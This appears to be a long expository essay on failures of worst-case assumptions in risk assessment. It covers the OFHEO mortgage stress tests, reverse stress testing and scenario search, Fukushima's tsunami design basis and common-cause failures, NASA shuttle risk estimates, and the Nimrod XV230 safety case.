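US house prices fell by almost 18% from the end of 2006. Frame and colleagues put the fall in OFHEO's scenario at 11%. The slides for an earlier talk, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013), show prices in the scenario rising 2% and then falling 13%, so the 11% is apparently the drop from the starting level. The early rise made the scenario milder than either figure suggests, because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan.

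Besides the scenario, OFHEO needed a model to predict how many borrowers would default at given house prices and interest rates. Frame and colleagues tested the model separately by giving it the prices and rates that actually occurred. Even then, actual defaults during the crisis were four to five times the prediction. At the end of 2007, the two-year default rate was about 2%, while the model predicted around 0.5%.

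OFHEO had estimated the model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In data from before 2000, borrowers who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely to default in recent data. When the researchers re-estimated the model every quarter, using the latest seven years of data, its errors after 2006 fell by about half. They then added credit scores, loan documentation, local unemployment and county house prices. This version predicted the sharp rise in defaults in 2006 and 2007, but predicted too many defaults from 2008 to 2010.

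### How much the model and the scenario each contributed

Frame and colleagues next used each version of the model to run the ten-year stress test on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of the companies' business. The legal minimum capital for guaranteeing these loans was 0.45% of their value. A stress test gives a useful warning only if its estimated losses exceed that minimum.

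| Default model | Estimated loss in the third quarter of 2008, OFHEO's price path | Loss first exceeds 0.45%, OFHEO's price path | Loss exceeds 0.45%, actual price path |
|---|---|---|---|
| As OFHEO published it | 0.51% | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | 1.7% | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Re-estimated, with added variables | 3.7% | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

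With OFHEO's own model and scenario, the warning would have come in the quarter when the companies collapsed. Correcting either the price path or the model's parameters would have produced it about nine months earlier. With the actual price path and the fullest model, it would have come two years before the collapse.

In their 2013 slides, Frame and colleagues called stale data "by far the most important" cause of the failure. That is true of the crisis itself but less clear for the years before it, when there was still time to act and the error from stale data was similar in size to the error from the assumed house-price path. Re-estimating the model raised the ten-year default forecast by 1 to 3 percentage points up to 2006 and by about 6 points by the end of 2008. Using the actual price path raised it by about 2 points throughout.

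Even the best version gave no warning before 2006. It implied that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. It missed the danger because it covered only loans already on the books, and more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. In 2002, the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, had advised OFHEO to leave out future loans because any assumptions about them would be "inherently speculative". But leaving them out also meant assuming that the companies would stop lending on the day the stress began.

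### Whether anchoring explains it

OFHEO created its house-price scenario by applying a legal formula to a real regional slump, not by making a forecast slightly worse, and the price indices contained no earlier national fall as deep as the one after 2006. Psychological anchoring therefore explains little here. The test was weakened more by its inherited assumption that borrowers would default as they had in the 1980s and 1990s.

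Frame and colleagues suggest legal and political reasons why OFHEO never revisited that assumption. The law required OFHEO to consult the public on the test and provide enough detail for anyone to reproduce it. OFHEO published every equation and parameter, which made any change laborious. It also depended on Congress for its annual budget, while the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. This gave OFHEO good reason not to propose changes that would raise the companies' capital requirements.

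The scenarios that the investment bank Lehman Brothers published in August 2005 look much more like adjustments from an expected case. In the base scenario, which the bank gave a 50% probability, growth in house prices slowed to 5% a year. Prices stayed flat for three years in the "Pessimistic" scenario and fell by 5% a year for three years in "Meltdown", which the bank gave a 5% probability. In both, growth then returned to the base scenario's 5%. According to the slides by Frame and colleagues, prices actually fell by about 10% a year from late 2005 to late 2008. That figure must come from a different index, since three such years add up to a fall of 27%. We can't tell from the published scenarios how Lehman's analysts chose them, so the pattern is consistent with anchoring but doesn't prove it.

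### Starting from failure

In a reverse stress test, the assessor chooses a loss and looks for a scenario that would cause it, rather than choosing a scenario and calculating the loss as in an ordinary stress test. A reverse stress test resembles a pre-mortem, except that the assessor also has to show with numbers how the scenario produces the loss.

ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* describes a large exercise of this kind that the European Central Bank ran in 2026. The ECB told 110 banks to assume that a geopolitical crisis had reduced their main capital ratio by at least three percentage points, and asked each to work out the crisis most relevant to its business. Their scenarios included wars, sanctions, energy shortages and cyberattacks. About a quarter of the banks included a Middle East conflict, such as one that closed the Strait of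 Hormuz.

A bank cannot make this test easier by choosing a mild scenario, because the scenario has to produce the required loss. But someone still has to set the size of that loss. The ECB chose three points because banking systems that lost capital in a given year over the past 15 to 20 years typically lost 2.25 to 2.5. The target is therefore a little worse than a typical bad year and far smaller than a loss that would make a bank collapse. Banks could choose a higher target, and about 20% did.

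Some banks needed much more extreme shocks than others to reach the target. The ECB points out that these banks may be unusually safe, or their models may not respond enough to bad news. A reverse stress test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could have raised the same doubt about OFHEO's published model. With that model, even the actual price fall of almost 18% would not have pushed estimated losses above the legal minimum at any time in 2006, so the test would have required a still deeper crash.

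The ECB also found that some banks were too optimistic about how they would recover. For example, 40% planned to sell assets and 22% to raise capital, although these measures work less well when many banks try them at once. The banks had imagined a crisis for the whole economy but sometimes still assumed that buyers and investors would behave normally.

### Searching all plausible scenarios

In a reverse stress test, people still have to think of a route to the loss. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, let a computer search for it instead. They describe a scenario as a list r of values for risk factors such as economic output, interest rates and exchange rates. They then measure its distance from the average scenario μ:

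D(r) = √[(r − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (r − μ)]

Here C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each factor varies and how the factors move together. Statisticians call D the Mahalanobis distance. For a single factor, it is just the number of standard deviations from the mean. For several factors, a combination of changes that usually occur together has a smaller distance than an unusual combination, and so counts as more plausible. The assessor chooses a bound k, and the computer looks for the scenario with the greatest expected loss L:

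worst loss = maximum of L(r) over all r with D(r) ≤ k

Breuer and colleagues compared this search with a hand-picked scenario for an invented bank that had lent €1 million to 100 borrowers. The loans were in either euros or Swiss francs, and the borrowers were rated either B+ (riskier) or BBB+ (safer). The hand-picked scenario, in which the economy shrank by 3%, had a distance of 5.42. The computer then searched for the worst scenario at the same distance.

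| Loans | Expected profit in the average scenario | If the economy shrinks by 3% | In the worst scenario found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss francs, B+ | €16,001 | €15,950 | −€98,101 |
| Swiss francs, BBB+ | €15,999 | €15,870 | −€95,591 |
| Euros, B+ | €16,000 | €14,249 | €13,291 |
| Euros, BBB+ | €16,000 | €15,811 | €15,626 |

A recession barely affected the franc loans, but a much stronger franc was disastrous because borrowers with euros owed far more. The bank's expected result worsened by about 11% of the amount lent, more than the 8% it had to hold as capital. For the euro loans, the hand-picked scenario already changed the factor that mattered most, so the search made less difference.

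Making a mild scenario gradually worse can also be misleading. For franc loans to BBB+ borrowers, the worst scenario within a distance of 4 was a weaker franc, which slightly reduced the value of the bank's margin and left a profit of €13,859. Within a distance of 6, the worst scenario was a much stronger franc, with a loss of €135,203. Someone who started with the mild scenario and made it more extreme would have moved the exchange rate in the wrong direction.

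### A worked example

Suppose that the loss is the sum of two risk factors, x and y. Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The distance formula then becomes

D² = (x² − xy + y²) / 0.75

Let the bound be 3. The two factors matter equally, so the worst scenario has x = y. Setting D² to 9 gives x² = 6.75, so both factors are about 2.6 and the loss is about 5.2.

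An assessor working by hand might instead choose (3, 0), which moves one factor by three standard deviations and leaves the other at its mean. The loss in this scenario is only 3. The scenario is also less plausible, at a distance of √12, or about 3.5, because the two factors tend to move together and only one of them moves here.

| Scenario (x, y) | Distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked: (3, 0) | 3.5 | 3 |
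| Second factor follows the first: (3, 1.5) | 3 | 4.5 |
| Worst within a distance of 3: (2.6, 2.6) | 3 | 5.2 |
| Worst within a distance of 3.5: (3, 3) | 3.5 | 6 |

Breuer and colleagues proved that once an assessor has fixed some of the factors, the most plausible values for the others are their expected values given the fixed ones. Here, y should be 1.5 when x is 3, and this change makes the scenario both more plausible and more harmful. The worst loss at the same distance as the hand-picked scenario is 6, so the assessor has missed half of it.

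The search is still centred on the expected case, because μ is the average scenario and the distances come from estimates of how the factors normally behave. If both means are really 1 instead of 0, the worst loss within the bound is 7.2 instead of 5.2. If the correlation is really 0.9, it is 5.8. Running the search does not reveal either error. In the bank example, a 3% fall in output counted as a change of 5.42 standard deviations, which should almost never happen. Yet the euro area's economy shrank by more than 4% in 2009, the year the paper appeared.

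The search also depends on the loss formula and the list of risk factors. If OFHEO had searched every plausible path of house prices with its old default model, it would have found a worse path but still greatly underestimated the defaults on that path.

### How the Federal Reserve chooses its scenarios

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, stress tests the largest banks every year and uses the results to help set their capital requirements. In October 2025, its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed publishing the models and scenarios for public comment and changing the framework for designing scenarios. Waller (2025), a Fed governor, supported the changes in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, arguing that they would make the process fairer and that outside feedback would improve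 the models.

Another governor, Michael Barr, voted against them. He had already used OFHEO as a warning in April, in *Statement on Stress Test Proposal* (Barr, 2025), which cited the research by Frame and colleagues and noted that OFHEO spent more than five years on public consultation and then never updated its models. He expects banks to object to anything that raises their capital requirements and to keep quiet about risks the models underestimate, gradually making the test milder. The comparison with OFHEO is imperfect, because the Fed plans to consult every year, which at least gives it a regular occasion to update its models.

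In the Federal Reserve's final scenario for 2026, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39% (regreport.info, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026). House prices fall far more than in OFHEO's test. Even so, Barr said the proposed version was at the low end of severity compared with earlier tests (*Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, 2025). The final version generally kept that severity (Federal Reserve, *2026 Final Supervisory Stress Test Scenarios*, 2026).

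Changes to the models may matter more. Barr reports that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised the banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a new model of bank revenues to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model relies on estimates from the banks, which would have an incentive to make them more optimistic.

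The Fed also decided in February 2026 to keep existing capital buffers until 2027. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said this would give the Fed time to correct any deficiencies in the models after public feedback. Barr (2026) dissented because the buffers would not reflect the banks' latest risks. The October proposal deals separately with how much discretion the Fed should keep in designing future scenarios. Barr worries that tighter limits on that discretion would make it harder to test for unusual or emerging risks, and easier for banks to prepare for the few conditions they know the scenario can contain.

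## The tsunami height assumed at Fukushima Daiichi

The Federal Reserve can revise its scenario every year, but the worst case for a nuclear power plant is harder to revise. It helps to determine how high above the sea the builders put the reactors, and changing it later may mean building a sea wall or moving heavy equipment. Engineers use the term "design basis" for the most severe conditions that a plant must withstand with its safety equipment still working. A plant has one for earthquakes, another for floods, and others for failures inside the plant.

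On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan caused a tsunami that flooded Fukushima Daiichi, a plant run by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors lost their cooling and melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The plant's official design basis, unchanged since 1966, assumed a tsunami height of 3.1 metres, but the water on the site reached about 15 metres.

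### A tide reading from 1960

In 1960, a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile, the largest ever recorded, sent a tsunami across the Pacific. At Onahama Port, about 50 km south of the future plant, the water rose to 3.122 metres above the port's reference level, from which the other heights given here are also measured. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), TEPCO used this reading as the plant's design basis.

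The natural ground at the site was 30 to 35 metres high. TEPCO dug away more than 20 metres of it, built Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres, and put the seawater pumps that cooled them at 4 metres. The IAEA's technical volume on safety gives the cost of pumping seawater up to the plant as the main reason. Lowering the site looked safe because the assumed tsunami was so low.

Tsunamis had reached 38 metres on the coast further north. But there was no record of a large earthquake directly off Fukushima in the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides under Japan. The records TEPCO relied on covered only a few hundred years, which is too short to rule out such an earthquake. If an event happens once in 1,000 years on average, a 400-year record has a 67% chance of containing no example (0.999⁴⁰⁰). For an event that happens once in 10,000 years, roughly the standard for nuclear plants, the chance is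 96%.

Engineers elsewhere commonly made up for short records by increasing the magnitude of the largest recorded earthquake and assuming that it would strike at the closest point to the site. TEPCO didn't do this for tsunamis. It also used the Chilean earthquake only as a source of distant waves, although that earthquake and the magnitude 9.2 earthquake in Alaska in 1964 were evidence of how strong an earthquake can be where one plate slides under another. The IAEA argues that the designers could therefore have assumed a magnitude 9 earthquake in the Japan Trench, though Japanese seismologists did not consider one credible even in 2011.

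### How the figure changed

Japanese regulations did not require TEPCO to reassess the tsunami risk, but it did so several times. The IAEA's volumes give these figures:

| Year | Height | Where the figure came from | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Water level at Onahama in 1960 | Pumps at 4 m, reactor buildings at 10 m or more |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | Simulations of known earthquakes | Raised the pumps |
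| 2007 | 4.7 m and about 5 m | Disaster plans of two prefectures | None |
| 2008 (trial) | 8.4–10.2 m in front of the reactors, up to 15.7 m elsewhere on the site | A known earthquake moved to the trench off Fukushima | Asked for more research |
| 2008–2009 (trial) | 8.7–9.2 m | A reconstruction of a tsunami in the year 869 | Proposed more surveys |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | Raised the pumps again |
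| March 2011 | 13.1 m tsunami, 15.5 m flood level | The actual event | |

TEPCO calculated the 2002 figure from scratch, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE). It ran 145 simulations, varying factors such as the position, depth and angle of the faults. The highest simulated wave came from a 1938 earthquake off Fukushima Prefecture, with its magnitude rounded up from 7.9 to 8. TEPCO did look for a worst case, but the method allowed large earthquakes only where they appeared in the historical record, which excluded the part of the trench directly off the plant.

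In 2007, TEPCO calculated the tsunami heights for earthquake scenarios that two prefectures had chosen for their disaster plans. These scenarios also came from historical records, and the calculated heights were lower than in 2002, so TEPCO made no changes. At Tokai Daini, a plant further south, one of the same scenarios gave a greater height than before, and the plant's operator raised the wall around the pumps.

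Only the 2009 revision was an adjustment in the ordinary sense, because TEPCO kept the earthquakes it had assumed in 2002 and updated the maps and tides. None of these revisions changed the official design basis. TEPCO made them voluntarily and never formally submitted the JSCE results to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA).

All the accepted figures kept the inherited assumption that no large earthquake would start in the trench off Fukushima. The first trial calculation in 2008 dropped this assumption. In 2002, a government research body called the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion had warned that a tsunami-causing earthquake of about magnitude 8 could occur anywhere along the trench. It had not described the fault in enough detail for a simulation, so TEPCO used a model of an 1896 earthquake further north and moved it south. The rest of the method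 was unchanged. The calculated water level at the southern end of the site was 15.7 metres, nearly 6 metres above the ground.

That is close to the 15.5 metres of March 2011, but the agreement is partly luck. The trial assumed a rupture 200 km long and 50 km wide, whereas the real one was about 500 km by 200 km. Waves from different parts of the real rupture also reached the plant at almost the same time and reinforced each other, which nobody had anticipated. In front of Units 1 to 4, the trial gave at most 9.3 metres, well below the real tsunami. It still correctly showed that seawater could cover the ground around the reactors, which was the most important result.

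The other trial used soil deposits from the tsunami of 869 to estimate its source. A wave from that source would have submerged the pumps but not the main site. TEPCO dug five boreholes along the coast and found tsunami deposits in the two to the north but not in the three to the south, which left the source uncertain.

### What TEPCO did with 15.7 metres

Okuyama's *TEPCO and its governance* uses court testimony and prosecutors' records to describe what happened inside the company. TEPCO's tsunami specialists decided around December 2007 to use the research body's warning, because new government guidelines required plants to consider even very improbable tsunamis. After the calculation in spring 2008, they began studying a breakwater and a sea wall.

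One of their managers, Kazuhiko Yamashita, told prosecutors that he "felt a strong sense of discomfort" with the figure and thought it unrealistic to protect the plant against a tsunami that high. On 31 July, Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the JSCE to study the question and to keep the existing height assumption until the JSCE answered. In 2025, Japan's Supreme Court upheld Muto's acquittal on a charge of professional negligence.

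The specialists had not expected this. Makoto Takao, who managed their work, testified that he "lost heart". His subordinate Toshimichi Kaneto thought the JSCE would confirm the danger, since he knew of no technical grounds for rejecting the warning. Toshiaki Sakai, who led the group, regarded the decision as "buying time". In 2009, the specialists proposed a team from several departments to work on protection. TEPCO turned that down too, but it set up a working group on tsunami measures in August 2010, seven months before the accident.

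For the first 40 years, until 2008, TEPCO's calculations left out the most dangerous tsunami source. After that, TEPCO had a severe scenario but did not act on it, like the students who wrote a worst case for their assignment and then predicted the same finish date as everyone else.

### Local records, scientific doubt and cost

The 2002 calculation did not start from the old figure, although the small steps from 3.1 to 6.1 metres fit the pattern that anchoring each figure on the last would produce. At the Onagawa plant, about 120 km further north, a different company assumed a tsunami of only 2 to 3 metres in 1970, then raised this to 9.1 metres in 1987 and 13.6 metres in 2002. It made these large revisions despite the low starting figure because the records for that coast included large earthquakes and high waves. The company had also built the plant on ground at 14.8 metres, above the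 13.8 metres that the tsunami reached there in 2011.

The comparison covers only two plants and two companies, so it can't rule out psychological anchoring at TEPCO, but it suggests that the choice of earthquakes mattered more than the previous height. The local records limited which scenarios the engineers simulated, and the engineers had little reason to look further because the whole industry accepted their method. Yamashita's discomfort with 15.7 metres could be a sign of anchoring, since the figure was so far from what he was used to. But he also objected to the countermeasures, so he may have been bothered by the cost or difficulty of building them.

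TEPCO had reasonable grounds for doubting that 15.7 metres was the right design basis. A disaster council in the Cabinet Office had decided not to plan for a large earthquake off Fukushima because none had ever occurred there, and the two prefectures and the JSCE had also left it out. TEPCO gave these decisions, along with the uncertainty about the tsunami of 869, as reasons for waiting. But they did not justify leaving the plant as it was while the research went on, because 6.1 metres was in doubt too. TEPCO could have protected the batteries and electrical equipment from flooding, or stored mobile equipment on higher ground, without settling the scientific dispute.

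The Japanese parliament's inquiry put much more weight on institutional interests. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It found that TEPCO opposed new safety rules because they could interfere with operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power and lacked the expertise to challenge the company. The report also found that TEPCO and NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. The government's own inquiry was milder in tone. Its *Wrap-up and Recommendations* attributed the direct causes mainly to the earthquake and tsunami, but also judged that TEPCO and NISA had prepared too little for a tsunami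 or a severe accident.

The commission interviewed 1,167 people and had legal powers to demand documents, so its account of the relationship between TEPCO and NISA deserves weight. But a general motive for resisting regulation does not prove why Muto postponed a decision in July 2008. The documents support different explanations for different periods. Reliance on local records explains the low figures up to 2007 fairly well. From 2008, the scientific dispute gave managers a respectable reason to wait, and the testimony suggests they accepted it more readily because they were reluctant to build the defences. Nothing in the record separates the effect of anchoring from the effects of these other causes.

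### Backups that fail together

The height of the tsunami mattered so much because of a second inherited assumption, that backup systems would fail independently. A nuclear reactor needs cooling for days after it shuts down, and the pumps and instruments need electricity. Fukushima Daiichi had several external power lines and 13 emergency diesel generators, at least two for each reactor. If one failed, another was supposed to take over.

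Suppose that a reactor has two backup generators and that each has a 0.001 probability of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each generator's failures have a cause that disables the other one too, such as a flood or contaminated fuel. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The probability of losing both is then

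0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

This is about one in 20,000, roughly 50 times the figure for independent failures. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, which covers shared causes. A third generator of the same kind would therefore hardly help if those causes disabled it too.

| Number of backups | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
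| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 20,000 |

Reducing the shared causes of failure works much better. If only 1% of failures were shared, the probability of losing both generators would fall to about one in 90,000. Putting one generator on higher ground may therefore help more than adding a third.

When the earthquake cut off external power to Fukushima Daiichi, 12 of its 13 backup generators started as designed, and the other was out of service for inspection. According to the IAEA, the tsunami then left only one usable. Most of the generators were in basements. Two newer, air-cooled ones were higher up and stayed dry, but they couldn't be used because their switchboards were in the basement. The one that kept working was at Unit 6, on the ground floor of a separate building. Flooding also destroyed the batteries or their connections in Units 1,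 2 and 4, so operators lost their instruments.

The external power lines had a similar weakness. Six of the seven led to the same substation, and some shared pylons. A single fallen pylon cut both lines to Units 5 and 6.

None of this appeared in the plant's probabilistic safety assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures would damage a reactor's core. In November 2010, four months before the accident, TEPCO estimated this frequency for Unit 1 at 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ per year, or about once in 26 million years. A complete loss of alternating-current power accounted for only 6% of that. The assessment put the chance of restoring external power within half an hour at 95% and assumed that Unit 1 could draw electricity from the neighbouring unit. It excluded floods, earthquakes and accidents at several reactors at once, the events most likely to make those assumptions false.

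TEPCO had already had a warning in 1991, when seawater leaked from a corroded pipe at Unit 1 and entered a generator room through the door and cable openings. The IAEA argues that after this leak, nobody should have put the frequency of flooding in the rooms with the generators, batteries and switchgear below once in 1,000 years per reactor. Such flooding would probably have led to core damage. On that reasoning, the true risk was about 25,000 times the figure TEPCO reported, even without a tsunami. The IAEA made this estimate after the accident, but from information TEPCO had 20 years earlier. It also points out that TEPCO's figures were at least 100 times lower than those for similar reactors elsewhere, which should have prompted someone to check them.

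The two assumptions made each other more dangerous. The backup generators gave real protection as long as the water stayed below the level of the ground around the buildings, but once it rose higher, it could disable nearly all of them within minutes. Nuclear engineers call this a cliff-edge effect. Underestimating the worst case by only a few metres can increase the harm disproportionately.

### The Space Shuttle estimates

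At TEPCO, engineers and managers disagreed about what to do with the same calculation. NASA is a clearer example of how estimates of risk can differ with people's positions in an organisation. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. His appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, reports estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew that ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from management. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

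NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights, a loss rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of at least two losses would have been about 39% if the engineers' figure had been right for every flight, and about one in a million if the managers' figure had been. Feynman collected the engineers' estimates after the Challenger disaster, so they had some benefit of hindsight, but so did the managers who defended the lower figure to him.

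The managers' and engineers' estimates differed by a factor of 1,000, although both groups worked on the same vehicle. Anchoring could account for a gap this large if the two groups had started from very different values. Managers may, for example, have started from the shuttle's run of successful flights, and Feynman criticised them for treating earlier flights that had survived damaged seals as evidence of safety. But Feynman suggested two explanations that each fit the split between the groups better than anchoring alone. Managers might have wanted to assure the government of success so that it would keep funding NASA, or they might have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so poorly with their engineers.

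## The Nimrod aircraft safety case

The Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, for almost 37 years when it lost one, XV230, to a fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a much longer record than the space shuttle, which had flown successfully 24 times before NASA lost Challenger. Eighteen months before the fire, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) and its contractors had finished a safety case in which they should have identified the danger.

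XV230 had just refuelled in mid-air. *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an account by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, says the first fire and smoke warnings came 11 minutes after the refuelling. The last radio contact was five minutes after that, and the pilot of another aircraft soon reported an explosion.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had reached a very hot air duct in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay, a space in the lower fuselage. The fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, though it could have leaked from a coupling between two pipes. The manufacturers had created the danger in stages. They installed the duct in about 1969, a cooling system that used its hot air in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

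If the fuel did overflow, every part involved may have worked as designed. An assessor who built a worst case by asking which component might break could therefore have missed the accident.

### How hazard H73 became "Tolerable"

BAE Systems, which had inherited the Nimrod from its manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. An MOD project team completed the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

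A safety case of this kind depends on a hazard log, a list of the ways the system could cause harm. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* describes the current procedure. Assessors record each hazard and the measures that control it, and they review the log regularly. A hazard stays open while it still needs work, and assessors then mark it as closed instead of deleting it. They also judge how likely and how severe each hazard is to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

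The fire hazard from the duct was number H73 in the Nimrod log. According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems listed the hazard but did not assess it properly, and left it "Open" and "Unclassified". The company left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified, many with only a vague recommendation for further work.

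BAE Systems presented the results to the project team and QinetiQ at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the customer signed off the work during a PowerPoint session "on a warm afternoon".

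The customer's project team could have discovered the problem from the reports but did not read them carefully. It had put a fairly junior person in charge and had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the work. QinetiQ signed off without reading any of the reports.

The project team then had to rate the hazards that BAE Systems had left open, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". The team's leader, Air Commodore George Baber, later told the inquest that mistakes in the hazard assessment had prevented the team from identifying the fault. Army Technology reports that he said putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw".

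In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems admitted "a number of failings" in how it had applied its own procedures. It accepted full responsibility for them and apologised.

### What an inspection would have shown

The safety case left H73 unassessed and contained false reassurance about the bay and its surroundings. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the MOD set up after the Review, lists the errors in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, and most of them would have been easy to correct.

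| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment in the area would detect and put out a fire | The area had no such equipment | Look inside the bay |
| The duct was in use only when the engines were starting | It was routinely in use throughout flights, for extra air conditioning | Ask the crew |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside it | The insulation had gaps, was missing from some parts and was in poor condition in others | Look inside the bay |
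| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 | Check maintenance records |
| No mention of fuel entering from outside | Fuel from a valve just in front of the bay could run back along the fuselage and get in | Check reports of earlier refuelling |

Anyone inspecting the bay would also have seen that it was a bad place for a leak. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) describes a tangle of fuel pipes with many leak-prone couplings, close to a duct that ran along the bottom of the bay, where fuel could pool.

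The safety case attributed its figure of one leak per million flying hours to "in-service data", but the data don't support it. At that rate, a fleet with 26 leaks a year would have to fly 26 million hours a year, which would take nearly 3,000 aircraft flying continuously. The figure may have been meant for a single coupling. Even then, if each aircraft had 500 couplings, the fleet would have had to fly 52,000 hours a year, equivalent to about six aircraft flying continuously.

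Leaking fuel does not cause a fire unless it reaches something hot enough to ignite it. According to the first three claims in the table, the duct was cold in flight and covered with insulation, and the aircraft had equipment to put out any fire, so a disaster would have required several things to go wrong at once. In fact, the duct was hot and partly exposed on an ordinary flight, so a disaster required only that fuel reach it.

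Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The full version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, so the people who could most easily have corrected the errors had almost no chance to see them.

### The belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave's main explanation was that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they thought they were documenting something they already knew. That belief helps to explain how the project team could rate H73 "Tolerable" when BAE Systems had supplied no proper assessment. Without new analysis, the team's most obvious starting point was the aircraft's reputation.

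The Nimrod's record was a poor basis for assuming it was safe, partly because the record was less clean than people remembered. The Military Aviation Authority mentions three earlier Nimrod losses. Bird strikes caused one, and a stall at low height caused another. In the third, electrical and mechanical failures started a fire that the crew could not put out, and they had to ditch. None of these accidents involved the same hazard as the later loss, but the third should have drawn attention to the danger of fire.

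The aircraft had also changed. Its first 20 years or so of service came before the permanent refuelling equipment was fitted, so they provided no evidence about that equipment's safety. The RAF used the Nimrod more heavily from the late 1990s, and its parts were ageing. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a duct of the same type ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

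Even a record with no fires of this kind would have been weak evidence that the risk was acceptably low. Suppose that 30 aircraft each fly 500 hours a year for 30 years, or 450,000 hours in total, without such a fire. If the true rate were one fire per 150,000 hours, the fleet would lose an aircraft every ten years on average, but it would still have a 5% chance (e⁻³) of a record that good. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most one per million hours would take about 3 million hours without a fire.

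The history of leaks may have raised confidence in the aircraft when it should have lowered it. Haddon-Cave borrowed the term "normalisation of deviance" from studies of the shuttle disasters. It describes people growing used to a fault because nothing terrible has happened yet, as NASA's managers did with the damaged seals.

Still, the belief that the aircraft was safe cannot explain everything. BAE Systems hid the number of open hazards, and a company that thinks hazards are harmless has less reason to hide them. Haddon-Cave also found that the company had planned the work badly, rushed it and cut corners. BAE Systems had recorded H73 as unfinished, so somebody had at least noticed that it needed more work. It did not start with a low estimate that someone failed to raise.

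Budget cuts and reorganisations also took attention away from safety. After a defence review in 1998, the MOD's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that by 2004, "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead. The cuts and reorganisations are well documented, though Aerossurance considers the Review's criticism of "business" principles poorly justified.

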